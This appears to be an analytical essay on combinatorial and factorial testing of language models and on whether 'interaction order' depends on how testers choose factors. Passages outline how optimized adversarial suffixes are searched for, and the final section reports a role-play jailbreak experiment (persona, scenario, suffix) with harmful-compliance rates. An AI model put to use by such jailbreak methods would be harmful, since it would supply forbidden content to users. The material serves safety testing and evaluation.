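# Does interaction order describe how language models fail when adversarial prompts can break them?

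## Interaction order and the failures it is meant to describe

Combinatorial testing checks software by trying its inputs in combination. A tester lists the properties of an input that might matter, gives each a few possible values, and runs enough tests to try the values together in pairs, threes or larger groups. The right group size depends on the interaction order, which is the number of properties that must coincide to cause a failure. The method has long been used on configurable software. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers have recently adopted it for large language models.

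Language models can fail in a way that casts doubt on the interaction order. Suppose a company runs a chatbot that should decline to explain how to forge a prescription. A tester varies the language, tone and framing of the request, tries every pair of values, and gets a refusal each time. A user then sends one of those same requests with a string of gibberish on the end, and the chatbot complies. The tests covered every pair of values for the factors the tester listed, but the gibberish was not one of those factors. The interaction order may be a property of the chatbot that the tester got wrong, or it may only be a property of the tester's list, in which case it is unclear what passing the tests shows.

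### Factors, cells and a four-test array

A factor is a property of the input that the tester varies, and its levels are the values it can take. O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, suggests factors for military evaluators who test language models, such as whether a prompt uses jargon, how many instructions it contains, and whether it requests forbidden information. These are named factors, meaning that a person can state them in words before testing begins. The tester's choice of factors and levels is the factor decomposition. For example, a tester could treat typing errors as a single yes-or-no factor, but O'Brien splits them into the number of errors, the importance of the misspelled word, and the kind of slip.

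The chatbot above has three factors with two levels each: language (English or Welsh), tone (neutral or urgent) and framing (a direct question or a short story). That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 full combinations, called cells. Each cell contains countless possible prompts. In the English, urgent and direct cell, for example, the tester will try one or a few of them.

Testing all eight cells is easy here and hopeless for larger lists, so testers settle for less. A set of tests has t-way coverage if every combination of levels of every t factors appears in at least one test. A covering array is a list of tests, usually a short one, that achieves this. For the chatbot, four tests give 2-way (or "pairwise") coverage:

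| Test | Language | Tone | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | neutral | direct question |
| 2 | English | urgent | short story |
| 3 | Welsh | neutral | short story |
| 4 | Welsh | urgent | direct question |

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), print the same array for three on-off switches. Two factors can be picked in three ways, each with four combinations of levels, so twelve pairs of levels need a test. Each test covers three pairs, and the array's four tests cover all twelve without repeats. Fögen and Lichter (2018), in *A Case Study on Robustness Fault Characteristics for Combinatorial Testing*, use an array of the same shape for an online checkout and observe that dropping one test leaves three pairs uncovered.

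The savings grow quickly with the number of factors. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs of ten values each, which has 10²⁰ full combinations. There are 4,845 ways to choose four of the inputs, and each choice has 10,000 combinations of values, which gives 48,450,000 four-way combinations to cover. Each test covers 4,845 of them at once, so 10,000 tests would be enough with perfect packing, and the paper's realistic figure is about 20,000. One tool covers all pairs in 180 tests. For n factors with v levels each, the number of tests grows roughly as $v^t \log n$. Testers care so much about the order t because the number of tests grows exponentially with t but only logarithmically with the number of factors.

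### Two things that "order" can mean

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also supplied the standard definition of order for software. They call the number of conditions required to trigger a failure the failure-triggering fault interaction (FTFI) number. Their example is a microwave oven whose control module fails when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes. The FTFI number is 2, so a test suite that covers all pairs of settings would find the fault.

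Trigger order is another name for the same quantity, the smallest number of factor settings that together suffice to cause a failure. The oven also fails on High at 20 minutes with the kitchen light on, but the light is not counted because it doesn't contribute to the failure. If a system has several faults, each has its own trigger order, and the largest determines how much coverage the tester needs.

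If the chatbot gives in to every urgent request in Welsh, whatever the framing, the trigger order is 2 and test 4 exposes the failure. If it gives in only when an urgent Welsh request is framed as a short story, the trigger order is 3. The array omits that combination and three others, so all four tests pass.

A failed test alone is not enough to determine the interaction order. If test 4 fails and the others pass, Welsh alone cannot be the cause, because test 3 was also in Welsh and passed. Similar reasoning rules out urgency alone and directness alone, but the cause could still be any of three pairs or the full triple. *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (Jin, Shi and Tsuchiya, 2021) studies arrays that can distinguish between such possibilities, though they require more tests. In its example of a shopping application with four parameters and 72 full combinations, a pairwise covering array has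 13 tests, while an array that can also identify one faulty pair has 24.

Statisticians use "interaction" differently. They write the measured outcome as a sum of contributions, some from single factors and some from factors jointly. NIST's *Process Improvement*, a handbook chapter on designing experiments, describes the model for three factors, which in full is

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1X_1 + \beta_2X_2 + \beta_3X_3 + \beta_{12}X_1X_2 + \beta_{13}X_1X_3 + \beta_{23}X_2X_3 + \beta_{123}X_1X_2X_3$$

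Here $Y$ could be the chatbot's failure rate, and each $X$ is 0 or 1 depending on the level of one factor. The model has three single-factor terms, three pair terms and one three-way term, which experimenters often omit for simplicity. A term's effect order is the number of factors in it. A nonzero pair term means that two factors together change the failure rate by more or less than the sum of their separate changes.

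The two orders can differ. Suppose the chatbot fails whenever a request is in Welsh and also whenever it is urgent. Either setting is enough, so the trigger order is 1. But the failure rate is $X_1 + X_2 - X_1X_2$. The last term avoids double-counting requests that are both Welsh and urgent, and this term has effect order 2. A tester who reports "a two-factor interaction" because of that term has not found a failure that needs two factors.

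### The rule for ordinary software

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei collect figures from several studies of recorded failures, which show how high trigger orders go in practice. The table gives the percentage of failures that took no more than a given number of factors to trigger.

| Factors | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
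| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| 5 | | 99 | 96 | | 100 |
| 6 | | 100 | 100 | | |

The interaction rule, drawn from such data, is that one or two factors cause most failures and progressively fewer failures need three or more. No failure in these studies needed more than six. If no failure of a system needs more than t factors, a test set with t-way coverage will expose every failure, as exhaustive testing would, with a small fraction of the tests. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes testing at 4-way to 6-way coverage as "effectively exhaustive", but adds that nothing guarantees finding every defect.

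The inference is valid under Jin and colleagues' definition, in which a test fails if and only if it contains at least one faulty combination of settings. Coverage puts every combination of up to t settings into some test, so if a faulty combination of that size exists, at least one test fails. The proof applies only if the system meets the definition, which requires that the settings determine the outcome and that the faulty combinations involve only factors on the tester's list.

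Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo's version of the inference requires that variables have a small set of discrete values and that behavior does not depend on complex sequences of events. Real inputs usually have too many values, so testers sort them into equivalence classes and assume that if one member of a class works, the rest work too. Kuhn et al. call that assumption "not unreasonable" for software when the classes are appropriate. Prompt testing relies on this assumption far more, because a class such as "urgent" contains a very large number of sentences.

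For the failure reports behind the rule, analysts mostly started from a known failure and counted the conditions needed to reproduce it. For the medical devices, only 109 of 342 recall records contained enough information to do this. Working backwards can make a failure look easier to foresee than it was. A low trigger order is little help when the tests omit the relevant factor or level. The loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, for example, has an FTFI number of 1, since the condition that triggered it was a horizontal velocity above that of Ariane 4. Covering single factors would have caught the fault only if somebody had made horizontal velocity a factor and included a level that high.

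Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that software failures involve few factors because programs contain few complicated branching points. In a sample of 7,685 branching conditions from avionics code, 74 percent tested a single variable and nearly 94 percent tested one or two. This explanation is sensible but partial, because the recorded failures tended to involve more variables than the branches did. It also concerns programs that people wrote line by line, whereas a language model has no line of code that checks, for example, whether the user sounds urgent.

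### What is different about a language model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The program usually picks at random, favoring more probable tokens, so the same prompt can produce different answers. According to O'Brien, the people who commission such systems often ask for "near deterministic behavior", and she lists consistency under repeated, identical input among the things to measure.

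Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. O'Brien's scoring scheme counts an appropriate refusal as a success. In a safety test, the relevant failure is a model supplying what it should have withheld.

Random draws complicate trigger order because settings can raise the chance of a failure without guaranteeing one. Suppose the chatbot fails on 1 percent of neutral, direct requests in English, and that Welsh, urgency and the story framing each add 5 percentage points. Every effect has order 1. No set of factor settings guarantees failure, so the tester has to choose a failure rate that counts as too high. One setting is enough to exceed a limit of 5 percent, so the trigger order is 1. For the same chatbot, the trigger order is 2 with a limit of 10 percent and 3 with a limit of 15 percent.

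Two prompts that share every factor level can still get different responses because they are worded differently. This within-cell variation is separate from the randomness of the draws, and more runs of the same prompt will not reveal it.

The gibberish from the opening example is an extreme form of it. An optimized suffix is a string of tokens, found by automated search, that makes a chosen output more likely when placed at the end of a prompt. In outline, the search starts from arbitrary tokens, tries replacements, and keeps those that raise the probability of the desired answer, until the model complies or the search reaches its limit. The string doesn't have to mean anything, and it is often unreadable.

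In the four-test array, an English, neutral, direct request with such a suffix belongs in the cell of test 1, which passed. The tester could add the presence of that particular string as a fourth factor, and if the string works on every request, the failure then has trigger order 1. But nobody could have added that factor before the search found the string. Making every token position a factor would not require knowing the string in advance, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, covering all pairs of positions would take at least 100,000², or ten billion, tests.

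### Three questions for the evidence

Once the factors are fixed, the interaction order is well defined for the microwave oven, at least as Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo describe it, because the settings determine what happens. For a language model, an order computed from one prompt per cell may reflect the tester's wording or one random draw. Checking whether the order is well defined therefore requires several prompts per cell, repeated runs of each prompt and, if the claim concerns trigger order, a stated limit on the failure rate.

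Two competent testers can describe the same prompts with different lists of factors. If one reports an order of 2 and the other an order of 4 for the same failures, the order depends at least partly on the choice of factors. That choice also affects what a given level of coverage means. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, states, "The factorization determines the guarantee".

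*Does the order bound the failures that nobody tested?* This question matters most for safety. Favorable answers to the other two would not settle it, because the order might be stable across the factors testers have tried while other failures depend on something else. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning systems, describes combinatorial testing as assuming that most failures are low-order. Fögen and Lichter explain that this must be assumed because the faults, and therefore their highest order, are unknown before testing. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo suggest taking the highest order from the failure history of similar systems and testing a little beyond it, for example covering five factors if no past failure needed more than four. For a language model, that figure is only as reliable as the failure history, which contains no gibberish strings if testers compiled it by varying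 only language, tone and framing.

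## How the order changes when the factors are redefined

Suppose a chatbot receives standing instructions from the company that runs it and a request from a user, each written in English or Welsh. It declines forbidden requests when both texts are in the same language and complies when the languages differ.

One tester describes this with two factors. A is 1 if the instructions are in Welsh, and B is 1 if the request is in Welsh. No single setting of A or B causes the failure, because each also occurs in a cell where the chatbot refuses, so the trigger order is 2. A colleague keeps A but replaces B with C, which is 1 if the two texts are in different languages. In logical notation, C = A xor B, where "xor" (exclusive or) means that exactly one of A and B is 1.

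| Instructions | Request | A | B | C = A xor B | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuses |
| English | Welsh | 0 | 1 | 1 | fails |
| Welsh | English | 1 | 0 | 1 | fails |
| Welsh | Welsh | 1 | 1 | 0 | refuses |

Since A and C together determine B, both testers distinguish the same four cells, and they agree about which prompts fail. But in the colleague's terms, the single setting C = 1 is enough to make a prompt fail, so the trigger order is 1.

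This changes which failures a given level of coverage can find. With A and B, a tester can get 1-way coverage from two tests, one all in English and one all in Welsh, and both pass. With A and C, 1-way coverage requires a test with C = 1, which fails. A tester who works in two languages might well think of "mismatched languages" before either language separately, so C is not a contrived property.

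The same thing can happen with any number of factors. Suppose a system has k on-off factors and fails when an odd number of them are on. Fixing k − 1 of the factors never settles the outcome, because the remaining one can still flip it, so the trigger order is k. Replacing the last factor with the parity of all k, which is 1 when an odd number of the original factors are on, again loses no information but lowers the order from k to 1.

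Parity failures, which depend on whether the number of factors that are "on" is odd or even, are the worst case for a covering array. If Welsh, urgent and short story count as "on", every test in the four-test pairwise array for language, tone and framing has either zero or two factors on. A chatbot that failed on odd counts would pass all four tests and fail in all four cells that the array leaves out. With ten factors, 512 of the 1,024 cells have an even count. Testing those 512 cells would cover every combination of settings for any nine factors, and the chatbot would still pass every test.

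Recoding the factors makes some failures simpler and others more complex. Suppose the chatbot fails whenever the request is in Welsh (B = 1). That failure has order 1 with A and B but order 2 with A and C, because B = 1 exactly when A and C differ. A recoding that keeps the same number of factors and levels only rearranges the cells of the grid, so the number of possible failure sets with any given order stays the same. One list of factors can therefore describe a particular system's failures more simply than another list of the same size, but it can't do so across all possible failure sets.

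### Merged factors and a circular one

Merging factors can change the order, as xor can. Suppose the chatbot fails on urgent requests in Welsh, a failure with trigger order 2. The tester could merge language and tone into one factor called "delivery", with four levels: neutral English, urgent English, neutral Welsh and urgent Welsh. The single level "urgent Welsh" now causes the failure, so the order is 1.

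The merger saves no tests, because covering the four levels of delivery takes four tests, as many as covering all pairs of language and tone did. If the tester keeps merging until a single factor has one level for every cell, every failure has order 1, but 1-way coverage then requires testing every cell. A low order therefore means that few tests are needed only if the factors also have few levels.

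Splitting a factor can raise the order of a failure. A failure caused by several slips in an important word has order 2 when it is described with two of O'Brien's factors for typing errors. If those two factors were merged, the same failure would be one level of a single factor and have order 1. If a tester recorded only whether a prompt contained typing errors, some prompts with errors would fail and others wouldn't, and this within-cell variation would look like noise.

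The extreme case is a factor defined as "belongs to the failure set", which is 1 for every prompt on which the model fails and 0 for the rest. Adding this factor gives any failure set order 1, whatever its order was before. Nobody can use it to plan tests, because filling in its levels requires knowing the failures already. But it shows that anyone who can choose the factors afterwards can always get an order of 1. The gibberish-string factor is nearly as circular, because a tester can add it only after a search.

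Trigger order is thus a function of both a failure set F, which is a set of prompts, and a factor decomposition D, which assigns each prompt its levels. F has no order until D is specified, just as 255 has no digit count until a base is chosen. It has three digits in base ten and eight in base two, and both counts are equally correct.

### Two expansions of one truth table

Fixing the factors doesn't remove every ambiguity, because the gap between trigger order and effect order can grow with the list of factors. The chatbot that failed on any request that was Welsh or urgent had trigger order 1 and a pair term. If a system fails whenever any one of n conditions holds, the trigger order is still 1, but the sum of products becomes

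$$f = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - X_i) = \sum_i X_i - \sum_{i<j} X_iX_j + \dots + (-1)^{n+1}X_1X_2\cdots X_n$$

The pair terms correct for double-counting, the triple terms correct the pair terms, and so on up to a term with all n factors, so the maximum effect order is n.

The gap can also run the other way, which is worse for a tester. Take three factors and let the system fail when all three agree, that is, in the cells (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Then

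$$f = 1 - X_1 - X_2 - X_3 + X_1X_2 + X_1X_3 + X_2X_3$$

The maximum effect order is 2 because there is no three-way term, but the trigger order is 3 because no two settings are enough to cause failure. The other six cells all pass, and together they cover every pair of levels, so pairwise coverage can miss the failure even when an experimenter correctly reports "no three-way interaction". Knowing the effect order would help only if the tester also estimated the coefficients. There are seven up to order 2, and the six passing tests cannot distinguish this system from one that never fails.

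For any table of outcomes over n on-off factors, the general form of the product expansion, often called the Möbius expansion, is

$$f(x) = \sum_{S} m_S \prod_{i \in S} x_i, \qquad m_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} f(T)$$

Here S runs over all sets of factors, and f(T) is the outcome when the factors in T are on and the rest are off. For a pair, the coefficient is the outcome with both on, minus each of the two outcomes with only one on, plus the outcome with neither on. Every coefficient is defined relative to a baseline cell in which all factors are off.

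The parity expansion, which mathematicians call the Fourier or Walsh expansion, has no baseline. It codes "off" as +1 and "on" as −1, so that $z_i = 1 - 2x_i$. A product of several z's is then −1 exactly when an odd number of those factors are on. The expansion is

$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat{f}_S \prod_{i \in S} z_i, \qquad \hat{f}_S = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{x} f(x) \prod_{i \in S} z_i$$

Each coefficient is an average over all $2^n$ cells. (The same expansion underlies some methods that study language models by masking words.) For two factors, the two expansions of three simple failure rules are:

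| The system fails when | Product expansion | Parity expansion |
|---|---|---|
| both factors are on | $X_1X_2$ | $\tfrac14(1 - z_1 - z_2 + z_1z_2)$ |
| at least one is on | $X_1 + X_2 - X_1X_2$ | $\tfrac14(3 - z_1 - z_2 - z_1z_2)$ |
| exactly one is on | $X_1 + X_2 - 2X_1X_2$ | $\tfrac12(1 - z_1z_2)$ |

The maximum order is the same in both columns, and this holds in general. Replacing each x by (1 − z)/2 turns a product of K factors into a sum of products of at most K factors, and it only rescales the one with all K factors. Greene (2023), in *A Primer for the Walsh transform*, proves the simplest case, that outcomes are additive (free of interactions) if and only if the parity expansion has no terms above order 1.

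The terms below the maximum order can differ between the product and parity expansions. When failure requires both of two factors to be on, the product expansion has a single pair term and no single-factor terms, while the parity expansion has single-factor terms as large as its pair term. Coefficients of the same order can also differ in size. For the system that fails when any of ten conditions holds, the ten-way coefficient has size 1 in the product expansion and about 0.001 in the parity expansion.

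That system also shows why the share of variance explained, a common summary of such models, is a poor guide to trigger order. The 1,023 non-constant parity terms are equal in size, so each explains an equal share of the variance between cells. The ten single-factor terms together explain about 1 percent. An analyst judging by these shares would call the system overwhelmingly high-order, although any one condition is enough to make it fail.

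Relabelling the levels within a factor, say by coding English as 1 and Welsh as 0, changes neither the trigger order nor the maximum effect order. The trigger order stays the same because only the names of the settings change. In the product expansion, relabelling the first factor turns $X_1X_2$ into $(1 - X_1)X_2 = X_2 - X_1X_2$, which adds a single-factor term, but the highest order is still 2. Listing the factors in a different sequence also leaves both orders unchanged. When all factors have the same number of levels, no other recoding preserves the order of every possible failure. Under any other recoding, some group of cells that used to share a setting no longer does, so a failure in exactly those cells, which had order 1, now has a higher order.

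The order also depends on the scale used for the outcome. *Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) discusses lung-cancer figures in which smoking multiplies the risk by 21.7, asbestos by 10.2, and the two together by 43.1. The combined effect is close to additive in probability but shows a clear interaction in log-odds.

### The dispute over protein interactions

Geneticists have argued at length about how much of this is convention. In their field, epistasis means that the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. To study it, they make many variants of a protein, measure how well each one works, and write the result as a sum of terms. A reference-based analysis measures effects from one sequence chosen as the "wild type", as the product expansion does from its baseline. A reference-free analysis measures them from the average of all variants,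 as the parity expansion does.

A mutation's apparent importance can depend on whether its effect is measured from the wild type or averaged over all backgrounds. Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2015), in *The context-dependence of mutations*, analyze all eight combinations of three mutations, two in a protein and one in the short peptide it binds. In the wild type, the mutation H372A weakens binding by about 2.05 kilocalories per mole, but if the peptide's mutation is already present, it strengthens binding by 1.71. Its average effect over all backgrounds is 0.23. An analyst who measures from the wild type would therefore report a large single-factor effect, while one who averages would report almost none. Both would report a three-way term of 1.67, because at the highest order no other positions remain to average over.

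Park, Metzger and Thornton argued in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* (2024) that reference-based methods had made proteins look more complicated than they are. They reanalyzed 20 datasets with a reference-free method. Single amino-acid effects and pair interactions, together with a simple curve to account for the limited range of the measurements, explained a median of 96 percent of the variance and more than 92 percent in every dataset.

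Park and colleagues illustrate the problem with references using a toy two-site protein, only one of whose four variants is active. The single-site effects explain 0, 33 or 67 percent of the variance, depending on which variant is the reference. This protein follows the "both factors on" rule from the table above, as does the chatbot that fails only on urgent requests in Welsh. For the chatbot, the separate effects of language and tone explain none of the variance if the baseline prompt is neutral English, and two thirds of it if the baseline is urgent Welsh.

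Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, had already replied to a preprint of that work. They proved that both kinds of model give identical predictions when fitted by least squares up to the same order, and that a linear formula converts one set of coefficients into the other. The two frameworks can represent the same sets of outcomes at any given order. They also objected to the name "reference-free" because the averages depend on which sites are in the study, so adding a site or fixing one changes the coefficients.

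Dupic and colleagues also objected to measuring importance by variance explained. They simulated a protein with 12 sites in which the single-site, pair and three-way terms each had the same total magnitude. Adding the three-way terms to the model raised the variance explained only slightly. For real measurements on one antibody, they chose the model's order by cross-validation, fitting the model to 80 percent of the variants and checking its predictions on the rest. The fifth-order model predicted best.

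Park, Metzger and Thornton replied in *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture* (2024). They agreed that fitted models of equal order make equal predictions, but argued that the models differ in meaning, since one describes average effects across all variants and the other describes effects on a particular sequence. They also attributed the appearance of large but unimportant high-order terms to an artifact. When they simulated a protein with no five-way effects, added a little measurement noise and fitted the full reference-based model, it produced five-way effects much larger than any of the lower-order effects.

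Dupic and colleagues' conversion formula guarantees that the maximum order is the same in both frameworks when the data are exact. But the other side's warning is sound for noisy data, where no coefficient is ever exactly zero and the analyst has to decide which terms are real. Anyone who estimates the order of a language model's failures from a limited number of random responses has the same problem.

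Later work explicitly treats the choice of framework as a convention. In *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call this choice a "gauge", a term borrowed from physics, and place the wild-type and averaging conventions in one family. In *Gaugefixer*, Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney (2026) give an example with two sequences, A and B, with measured values of 0 and 2. An analyst can write this as a constant of 1 with effects of −1 for A and +1 for B, or as a constant of 0 with an effect of 2 for B. Both versions predict the same values, so the data can't be used to choose between them.

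The members of the family differ partly in the probability distribution over sequences used for averaging. A uniform distribution gives global averages, while one concentrated near a single sequence describes that sequence's neighborhood. Prompt testers face the same choice, and it matters for safety because an interaction that looks negligible when averaged evenly over all cells can still dominate in the few cells an attacker would pick.

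Although the geneticists disagree, they use the same factors and levels. The factors are the positions in the protein chain, and the levels are the amino acids that can fill them. Testers who describe prompts by tone and framing have no agreed list of factors, so they face every problem in the genetics dispute and must also choose how to divide a prompt into factors.

### Miller's weather

Philosophers of science encountered the problem of decomposition in the 1970s while debating truthlikeness, or how close a false theory comes to the truth. A natural way to measure truthlikeness is to count the features that the theory gets wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on truthlikeness explains David Miller's objection to this approach with an example about the weather.

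Suppose that it is in fact hot, rainy and windy. A theory that predicts cold, rainy and windy weather makes one mistake. A theory that predicts cold, dry and still weather makes three. Now introduce two new words. The weather is "minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or neither, and "arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or neither. The true weather is hot, minnesotan and arizonan. Counting mistakes in the new vocabulary reverses the ranking:

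| Theory | Mistakes about hot, rainy, windy | In the new vocabulary | Mistakes about hot, minnesotan, arizonan |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

"Minnesotan" is constructed the same way as the mismatched-language factor, with its levels swapped. It can be defined as a compound of "hot" and "rainy", but "rainy" can equally be defined as a compound of "hot" and "minnesotan", since the weather is rainy exactly when it is both hot and minnesotan or neither. A speaker who grew up with "minnesotan" could therefore call "rainy" the artificial compound. Logic alone doesn't determine which property is artificial, just as it doesn't determine which of B and C to use in the chatbot example.

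The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. One, which goes back to Pavel Tichý, is that the two vocabularies do not describe the same possibilities. On this view, a possibility is partly defined by which other possibilities are close to it. Cold, rainy and windy weather is one step from the truth in the old vocabulary, while its supposed translation is three steps away in the new one, so they cannot be the same possibility. This reply does not help testers, because a Welsh request under English instructions is the same text whichever factors a tester uses to describe it.

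The other reply is that some properties "carve reality at the joints" and others don't. David Armstrong, for example, thought that developed science tells us which properties are genuine. But we may not know which ones are while the inquiry is still going on. The encyclopedia entry suggests that there might still be evidence, such as whether the properties enter into causal relations.

Any inference from tested prompts to untested ones needs some answer to the question of which factors to use, so giving up on that question is unattractive. Titelbaum (2010) argues in *Not Enough There There* that dependence on language is a problem for every account of how to draw conclusions from evidence, including informal ones, because evidence alone contains too little information to favor one conclusion over another. In testing, the choice of factors supplies part of the missing information.

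### When one list of factors deserves preference

Testers need reasons to prefer one list of factors over another for a practical purpose, but the factors don't have to match natural divisions in the world. Testers can reasonably ask that they be able to set the factors independently, that they know the factors before testing begins, and that the factors predict results in untested cells.

Independence means that the tester can change one factor of a prompt without changing the others. Berrington de González and Cox draw a related distinction in statistics between factors that could have been different for the same individual, such as a treatment, and intrinsic factors that define who the individual is. A tester can translate a request but can't directly switch whether it belongs to the failure set. Checking for independence also reveals when a list of factors only looks like a grid. With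 O'Brien's factors, a prompt with zero typing errors has no kind of typing error, so some cells are empty.

This test mildly favors A and B over A and C. Translating the request changes B but not A, and translating the instructions changes A but not B. To change A while holding C fixed, the tester has to translate both texts. A and B also vary separately in real use, because the company writes the instructions and the user writes the request. But this describes how people produce prompts, and the model may still respond to the mismatch (C).

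The demand that testers know the factors in advance rules out the circular factor, and it rules out a gibberish string that only a search could have found. It also removes the temptation to look at the failures first and then choose the recoding that makes them simple. It does not rule out C, or the merged "delivery" factor, if the tester wrote them down beforehand. (A pattern in the model's internal activations could also qualify if somebody had identified it earlier, though nobody can type one into a prompt.)

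Prediction is the most demanding of the three, and it can settle disputes that the other two leave open. Suppose the two testers have found that the all-English prompt passes and both mixed prompts fail, but they haven't yet tried the all-Welsh prompt. The first tester, who uses A and B, proposes that the trigger order is 1. That implies that Welsh in either text is enough to cause the failure, so the all-Welsh prompt should fail too. The colleague proposes that mismatch is the only cause, so the all-Welsh prompt should pass. Both hypotheses have order 1 in their own terms and fit all three results, but testing the all-Welsh prompt would decide between them.

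A tester would hold back many cells, fit a low-order model to the others under each list of factors, and compare how well the models predict the held-back cells. Dupic and colleagues used this kind of cross-validation to choose an order, and it correctly gave 3 for their simulated protein with interactions up to order 3. With prompts, a tester could use it to choose a list of factors as well as an order. The comparison is fair only if each list gets a similar number of tests, because a merged factor with a level for every cell can fit any results without predicting the held-back ones.

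The three demands can conflict. For example, A and B may be easier to set while C predicts better. Prediction should then carry the most weight, at least when the tester wants to use coverage as evidence, because a coverage claim is valuable for what it is meant to predict about cells that nobody ran.

The order depends on how testers define the factors as well as on the model. Once they have fixed the factors, evidence can refute the claim that the trigger order is at most t. This requires one failing cell and enough passing cells to show that no t of the failing cell's settings are sufficient for failure.

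One example is the chatbot that gives in only when a request is urgent, written in Welsh and framed as a short story. Test 4 of the array combined urgency with Welsh, test 3 combined Welsh with a short story, and test 2 combined urgency with a short story. The chatbot passed all three tests. If it still passes in repeated runs and with several wordings, no pair is enough to cause the failure, so the order is at least 3 for those factors.

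Confirming that the interaction order is at most t is much harder than refuting it, because a proof would generally require testing every cell. A tester who assumes this limit therefore depends on how well low-order models have predicted held-back cells for the same factors and similar systems.

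## Factorial experiments on named features of prompts

Some of the first combinatorial tests of language models used the words of a sentence as factors. In *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing* (2023), Garn, Kampel and Leithner took yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ benchmark and looked up synonyms for their words. Each word was a factor, its synonyms were the levels, and they used a pairwise test set to choose which rewrites to run. They assumed that each rewrite kept the original question's meaning, so the benchmark's answer should still be correct. They ran the rewrites on two early models, T5 and LLaMA, to show that testers could generate, run and score such tests automatically.

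These factors are specific to one sentence. Synonyms for the third word of one question don't help describe another question, so an interaction order found for the first wouldn't carry over to the second.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (2025), Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues varied the order of the answer options, a feature of every multiple-choice question. Four options can appear in 24 orders. The team used a sequence covering array, which covers orderings instead of combinations of levels. At strength 3, any three options must appear in each of their six relative orders somewhere in the array. There are 24 of these three-option orders. Each test covers four of them, and six tests cover them all without repeats.

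The team tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on eight subjects from the MMLU benchmark. A question counted as a failure if any of the six reorderings changed the model's answer, even if the original answer was wrong. The failure rate was 21 percent in marketing, 50 percent in philosophy and 98 percent in algebra. The algebra figure is weak evidence about the effect of order, because the model got only 21 of 100 original questions right, which is no better than guessing. A model that guessed afresh each time would give the same answer to all seven versions of a question only once in 4,096 questions.

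For four subjects, the team also ran all 24 orders. In business ethics, the full set exposed 70 unstable questions, and the six-test array caught 63 of them. In the other three subjects, the array caught 78, 88 and 100 percent. These results give only limited support for testing at strength 3, because the array was compared with all 24 orders and not with six picked at random. If half of all orders change the answer to a question, six random ones will miss the problem only about once in 64 tries.

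The array also never moves the option listed first in the original question to third place. Suppose that a model goes wrong whenever the correct answer is third. If the tester uses "position of the correct answer" as a factor, this failure has a trigger order of 1. If the tester describes orderings by relative order, the failure involves all four options, because the correct answer is third only if exactly two of the others come before it. The array can therefore miss the failure when the correct answer was originally listed first. Such a failure is plausible, since earlier studies that Chandrasekaran and colleagues review found that models prefer particular positions.

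If the relative order of three options were enough to change a consistent model's answer, the array would detect the change. For the seven business-ethics questions it missed, the changes must therefore depend on the full ordering, including positions, or come from random variation. The team found that GPT-3.5 sometimes answered the same ordering differently, and they suggest that test sets for language models should include each combination more than once.

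### Role-play in three parts

Factorial experiments model how combinations of a few factors affect behavior by comparing failure rates across those combinations. Combinatorial tests are used to find failures and, as *TestifAI* points out, do not model these effects.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, ran such an experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to supply what it would normally refuse. They divided role-play jailbreaks into three components: a persona, which gives the model an identity and an assignment; a scenario, which places the request in a situation; and a suffix, which sets out the task, the rules and the form of the answer. They wrote the suffix beforehand as readable text instead of optimizing it, so all three components are named factors.

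The team wrote four versions of the role-play and applied all eight combinations of components to 457 harmful requests from the public benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench. A language model classified each response as a refusal, harmful compliance or something else. The table gives averages for three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Components present | Harmful compliance (%) | Refusal (%) |
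|---|---|---|
| none | 13.9 | 78.0 |
| persona | 17.7 | 73.3 |
| scenario | 19.3 | 64.0 |
| suffix | 26.4 | 64.6 |
| persona, scenario | 50.5 | 23.6 |
| persona, suffix | 50.9 | 40.3 |
| scenario, suffix | 65.8 | 23.7 |
| all three | 80.2 | 4.4 |

Without a persona, adding the scenario raises harmful compliance by 5.4 points if the suffix is absent and by 39.4 points if it is present. The difference, 34.0 points, is the interaction between scenario and suffix. With a persona, adding the scenario raises compliance by 32.8 points if the suffix is absent and by 29.3 if it is present, so the interaction is −3.5 points. When Chowdhury and colleagues add a fourth model, Qwen3-14B, the average interaction becomes +35.0 points without a persona and −9.2 with one.

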